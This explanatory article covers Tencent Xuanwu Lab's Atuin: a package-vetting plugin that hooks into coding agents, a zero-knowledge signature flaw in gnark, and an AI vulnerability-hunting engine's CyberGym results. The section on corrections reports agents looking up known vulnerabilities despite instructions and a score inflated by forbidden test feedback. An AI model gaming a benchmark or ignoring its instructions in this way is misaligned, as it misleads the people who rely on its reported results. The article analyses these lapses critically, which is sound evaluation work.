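These agents had no trouble with Python package versions, though Model A almost always chose old ones. They mostly added Python packages with a command that looks up the latest release. GitHub Actions has no such command, so they wrote those versions from memory. Chen's result may well be right for Model A, but it does not hold for every agent that writes Python. An old version is also not necessarily vulnerable, and the agents sometimes chose one on purpose because the newest release would not work with the rest of the project.

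### The Atuin plugin

Companies usually scan for bad packages after a programmer has submitted code. By then a coding agent may already have downloaded and run them. To catch them earlier, the lab offers a free plugin for CodeBuddy Code, Tencent Cloud's coding agent. The plugin is called Atuin, like the lab's software-mapping system, whose database it uses. It relies on a hook, a point at which the agent pauses so that another program can check the agent's next action.

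Chen illustrated the process with a request for a Python website. The agent drafts a list of packages that includes an invented name and Django 4.2.7, a version of a popular web framework that has an SQL injection vulnerability. Before the agent can save the list, the plugin looks up each entry to check whether the version has a critical known vulnerability, whether the package is known to be malicious and whether the name is invented. It then replaces Django 4.2.7 with the latest secure version and the invented name with the correct one. The agent continues without the user having to do anything.

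Repair is one of four possible responses. If the plugin finds no risk, it allows the action. If it finds a problem that it can't repair, it sends the agent an explanation of the risk and prompts it to retry with another choice. If the package is malicious, the plugin blocks the whole operation and raises an alert. In Chen's example of a block, a user mistakenly asks for a package called "aihottp", and the agent is about to install a poisoned package as a result. The plugin covers Python, JavaScript, Go, Rust and PHP.

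Chen did not report how often the plugin catches a bad package or wrongly changes a good one. The closest evidence comes from Sharma and colleagues, whose tool YUL also checks packages before the agent saves its list. When it finds a problem, YUL rejects the list and gives the version to use, but the agent has to make the correction. After choosing an outdated version, Claude Code ended up with the latest release in 39 of 42 runs and OpenCode in 52 of 54.

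Some of the failures are relevant to Atuin's retry response. DeepSeek's model sometimes treated YUL's message as a prompt injection because the message recommended releases newer than the model's training data. In two runs it never accepted the correction. Claude did not call the message an injection, since Claude Code's instructions tell it to treat messages from hooks as coming from the user. Silent repair avoids this problem, but an agent that isn't told its choice has changed may go on writing code for the old version.

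YUL requires the latest release, while Atuin intervenes when a version has a known critical vulnerability. Atuin's rule should interfere less with projects that need an older release for good reason, but it works only if the lab knows about the vulnerability.

Other defences concentrate on the names. *PackMonitor* (2026) describes a method that prevents invented names while the model is still generating text. A simpler check looks up the package in the registry, but that stops working as soon as an attacker registers the name. Raj and Sahu found that half of the suspect names in their tests already existed on PyPI. That share is probably too high, because 36 of those 90 warnings were for "pil", which Python programmers correctly write when they use the real package Pillow. Still, a tool has to judge whether an existing package is trustworthy. Atuin does this by comparing it with known malicious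 components, which may not include a package that an attacker uploaded an hour ago.

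## Atuin and the use of AI to find vulnerabilities, 2015 to 2026

The database behind the coding plugin comes from Atuin, the mapping system that Xuanwu Lab began in 2015. Atuin searches the internet for programs, then installs and analyses them without human help. Installation is hard to automate because programs have different installers and buttons to click. Chen wrote that Atuin was the first system to install software from across the internet with no manual adjustment. He called it a search engine for binary software, meaning programs in the compiled form that users receive. By February 2026 it had catalogued over 50 million applications and more than ten million samples of components and developer kits.

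A catalogue like this helps when someone finds a flaw in a component that many programs share. In February 2019 a researcher at the security company Check Point disclosed a flaw in WinRAR, a popular program for opening compressed files. The flaw was in a 19-year-old library that nobody had updated since 2006. WinRAR's makers could fix their own program, but any other program with a copy of the library would stay vulnerable until its makers did the same. Tencent Xuanwu Lab then screened software across the internet for the flaw.

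Chen reported that Atuin had also helped China's cybersecurity authorities in several emergencies. It won an award at the World Internet Conference in 2017 and another from a Chinese trade association in 2025.

The lab's older mapping system, Atuin, traced known flaws through millions of programs. By August 2025 the lab was also using the name for an automated engine that looked for new vulnerabilities. It is unclear how much of the older system went into the engine. The lab had been studying uses of AI in security since before the release of ChatGPT.

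### The gnark flaw

That August the engine found a serious flaw, CVE-2025-57801, in gnark, an open-source library for zero-knowledge proofs. Such a proof lets someone show that they know a secret that meets certain conditions without revealing it. The lab mentioned in the title of its account that a project of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, uses gnark. Using gnark does not by itself make the project vulnerable, because the danger depends on how a program uses the library's signature checks.

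The flaw affected two kinds of digital signature, EdDSA and ECDSA. An EdDSA signature consists of a point R on a curve and a number S. To check it, the verifier tests whether

S × G = R + h × A

Here G is a fixed point, A is the signer's public key, and h is a number computed from R, A and the message. Multiples of G repeat after a fixed number of steps, called the order, much as the hours on a clock do, so S and S plus the order give the same result.

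Suppose the order were 13. If a signature with S = 5 passes the test, then S = 18 passes too, because adding 13 doesn't change the result. A careful verifier also requires S to be at least 0 and below 13, so it accepts only S = 5. According to the maintainers' advisory, *gnark is vulnerable to signature malleability in EdDSA and ECDSA* (GitHub, 2025), gnark's code lacked this range check.

A second valid form of a signature is harmless by itself, since it is valid only for the same message. It becomes a problem when a system identifies used signatures by their values. For example, a private payment system might attach a signature to each coin. To spend a coin, the owner proves that they hold a valid signature without showing it, and publishes a nullifier, a number that marks the coin as spent. If the system computes the nullifier from R and S, the owner can spend the coin once with S = 5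 and again with S = 18. Both proofs are valid, but the nullifiers differ, so the system treats the second payment as if it came from a new coin. The owner can double spend in this way without the signing key.

In an ordinary system, whoever receives the signature could notice that 18 is too large, but a zero-knowledge system keeps the signature secret, so the proof itself has to include the check. The attack cannot create a signature for a coin that never had one, and it fails if the nullifier comes from something the owner can't vary, such as a serial number covered by the signature.

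The maintainers fixed the flaw in version 0.14.0, but their first patch was off by one and allowed S to equal the order. In the toy example, 13 would have passed as another form of 0. They thought this was unlikely to be exploitable, because an attacker would first have to solve a very hard problem to get a signature with such a value. They closed the gap after another user reported it.

Guancheng Li, Xiaolin Zhang and Yu signed the lab's account of the find, which rated the flaw 8.6 out of 10 for severity. They credited Atuin with the discovery and wrote that the lab had then reproduced the flaw with two teams from Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The maintainers credited the engine alongside all three groups. (One of the university teams belongs to Professor Yu Yu, who is a different person from Yu Yang.)

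Cryptographers have long known about this type of mistake. A human reviewer with a checklist could have caught it, yet it survived in a published cryptography library. The discovery shows that Atuin could find a real flaw in software that people use, but one success doesn't show how many false alarms the lab had to discard.

### A manager and its specialists

The lab described a later version of the engine in *Tencent Xuanwu Atuin AI on CyberGym*. This version works on source code, compiled programs and JavaScript bundles, and it divides the work among several AI agents.

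A manager agent breaks an investigation into stages and assigns them to specialist agents. It also records which theories have failed, what evidence is still missing, and which crashes did not match the flaw under investigation. The specialists have different skills, including one for locating a flaw and another for building the proof of concept. To locate a flaw, an agent forms a theory about its cause and tests it by both reading the code and running the program. Building the proof of concept can be harder, because the input has to pass the program's earlier checks and still be malformed in the exact place that triggers the flaw.

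The agents follow written procedures based on how human experts work. To verify a vulnerability, for example, an agent first checks that it understands the environment and that its input can reach the suspect code. It then improves the input step by step and judges whether the resulting evidence is good enough.

On a long task, an agent can get stuck or wander off, often by starting work on a different crash it finds nearby. Each agent therefore keeps a to-do list with its plan, the steps it has finished and whatever is blocking it. Hooks like those in the plugin check for stalling or drift and remind the agent to return to the procedure.

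### The CyberGym scores

CyberGym, a benchmark from the University of California, Berkeley, consists of about 1,500 old vulnerabilities from real software projects. All of them were first found by fuzzing, or feeding a program masses of odd inputs until it crashes. At the default level, the AI system gets the vulnerable source code and a short description of the flaw, and has to produce an input that triggers it. The input must crash the vulnerable version but not the repaired one, because an input that crashes both has triggered a different bug.

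The lab ran Atuin on GLM-5.1, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, also known as Z.ai. Atuin solved 1,265 of 1,506 tasks, a pass@1 of 84.0 percent. Pass@1 is the share of tasks solved with one run per task, though a run of Atuin can involve many agents and candidate inputs. Zhipu had reported 68.7 percent for the same model in Claude Code. Tencent Xuanwu Lab's *Xuanwu Atuin AI on CyberGym* reports that Atuin solved 1,278 of 1,507 tasks, or 84.8 percent, with the newer GLM-5.2.

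The 0.8-point improvement, which the lab called "modest but meaningful", could easily be luck. For a success rate p on n tasks, the standard error is the square root of p(1 − p)/n. With p = 0.84 and n = 1,506, this is 0.0094, or about one percentage point. The difference between two such scores has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so the true effect of the new model could plausibly be anything from a loss of two points to a gain of three. Because both runs used almost the same tasks, some of the error may cancel out, but calculating how much would require the results for each task.

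The 15.3-point lead over Claude Code, or about 230 tasks, is around ten times its standard error, so it can't be due to chance. The lab concluded that Atuin's design greatly improved what the model could do. That is probably right, although two different organisations ran the two tests, and the lab did not report how much computing Atuin used per task. A team of agents that tries many inputs and reviews its own work may simply use more computing than one coding agent. The lab also did not switch off the manager, the procedures or the drift checks one at a time, so the results don't show which of them mattered.

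### Corrections and shortcuts

The first published score was higher, at 85.1 percent. After a discussion with the CyberGym team, the lab acknowledged in a note of 2 July 2026 that part of the run had broken the rules. The agents had received feedback from the test server based on the repaired version of the program, which lets an agent tell whether it has hit the right bug. Working this out is much of the difficulty. The lab replaced the feedback with an internal reviewer, which judges from the description alone whether a crash looks like the right one. The corrected score was about 17 tasks lower.

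The agents could also cheat by looking up the answers, because the vulnerabilities are old and often have public write-ups. In the GLM-5.1 test, the lab left the internet connection open but told the agents not to search for known vulnerabilities. It then had AI models review every successful run. The lab discarded and repeated 127 runs in which agents had looked up vulnerabilities despite the instruction. It also repeated 162 runs that had failed for technical reasons, such as a lost network connection.

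Staff then checked 50 of the runs that the AI reviewers had passed and found no further lookups. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because if 6 percent of the passed runs had contained a missed lookup, a sample of 50 would still show none about one time in 22. Six percent of the successes would amount to about five points, which is much more than the gain from the newer model but only a third of the lead over Claude Code.

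For the GLM-5.2 test, the lab properly blocked the shortcut by letting the agents connect only to model providers, the Python and npm package registries and internal services. The score did not fall, which suggests more strongly than the spot check did that hidden lookups had not greatly inflated the earlier result. But the model had also changed, so a real improvement could have made up for some of the points previously gained by cheating.

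Some of the old bugs and their fixes may have been in GLM's training data, and blocking network access doesn't prevent the model from using what it learned in training. This could raise all the scores, but it can't easily explain the lead over Claude Code, which used the same model.

### Later scores

Other systems soon overtook Atuin. *全球第三，领先OpenAI！上海团队研发出能发现安全漏洞的AI智能体* (上观新闻, 2026) reports that DoGNAVY, from the Shanghai security company DARKNAVY and a Chinese AI research institute, reached 90.8 percent with GLM-5.2 on 5 August 2026, placing third behind systems from Microsoft and Google. NSFOCUS, Yu's former employer, reported 93.6 percent with GLM-5.2 and then 95.0 percent with GLM-5.3. *以AI技术赋能全球漏洞治理，360图龙锋入选世界互联网大会实践案例* (徐, 2026) reports that by November the Chinese security company 360 led the ranking at 99.4 percent with its system Tulongfeng.

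The models improved as well. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find vulnerabilities by having it practise on security tasks. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, the model scored 84.5 percent in August 2026, about the same as Atuin did with GLM-5.2.

| System | Model | CyberGym score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Zhipu's test) | GLM-5.1 | 68.7% |
| Atuin | GLM-5.1 | 84.0% |
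| Atuin | GLM-5.2 | 84.8% |
| DoGNAVY | GLM-5.2 | 90.8% |
| NSFOCUS AI | GLM-5.2 | 93.6% |
| Z.ai's own result | GLM-5.3 | 84.5% |
| NSFOCUS AI | GLM-5.3 | 95.0% |
| Tulongfeng | 360's security model | 99.4% |

Three systems used GLM-5.2, and their CyberGym scores range from 84.8 to 93.6 percent. This spread supports the lab's argument that the system around a model matters a lot, but Atuin's system scored lowest of the three. A better model can replace some of that engineering, as GLM-5.3 did within months, yet NSFOCUS still scored about ten points higher with GLM-5.3 than Z.ai reported. A score of 99.4 percent leaves only about nine tasks unsolved, so CyberGym can no longer separate the best systems.

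### From reproducing flaws to discovering them

A high score on CyberGym shows that a system can reproduce a known flaw from a description. At the default level, the description narrows down where to look and what to look for. That is more help than 上观新闻 implied when it compared the test to handing a programmer a million lines of unfamiliar code and revealing only that they contain a vulnerability. Someone examining new software has no such description, doesn't know whether a flaw exists, and must decide when to stop searching. Their false alarms also take up the maintainers' time.

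Evidence that an AI system can discover vulnerabilities has to come from new flaws in real products. Atuin's main published example is still gnark. By comparison, 360 says it has found over 15,000 vulnerabilities with Tulongfeng, in products including Windows and Office, and Z.ai says it has found more than 2,400 with its GLM models. These totals are hard to compare because they can mix trivial flaws with critical ones. A lab that publishes little may also have found more than it has announced.

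Tencent Zhuque Lab, another group at the company, has published more about its discoveries than Xuanwu has. *Discovering 33 zero-day vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that the lab's system, Blue Team Bot, found 33 new flaws in software such as the Linux kernel and the agent OpenClaw. Seventeen were critical or high-risk, and the projects concerned confirmed all 33. Zhuque also stressed the system around the model, and wrote that performance with the same model could differ by orders of magnitude depending on that system.

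Zhuque published this on 9 April 2026, two days after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities. Anthropic gave access only to selected organisations, through Project Glasswing. Analysts at the consulting firm IDC, quoted in ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos*, complained that the programme shut out Chinese security companies, which would have to develop the technology themselves. For those companies, it matters a good deal how well a system like Atuin can find vulnerabilities with a model available to them.

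Zhuque predicted in its commentary that finding vulnerabilities would become common and that whoever could pick out the dangerous ones first would have the advantage. Neither Xuanwu nor Yu signed the commentary. No first-hand, dated statement by Yu about AI and security, or about Mythos in particular, has been found.
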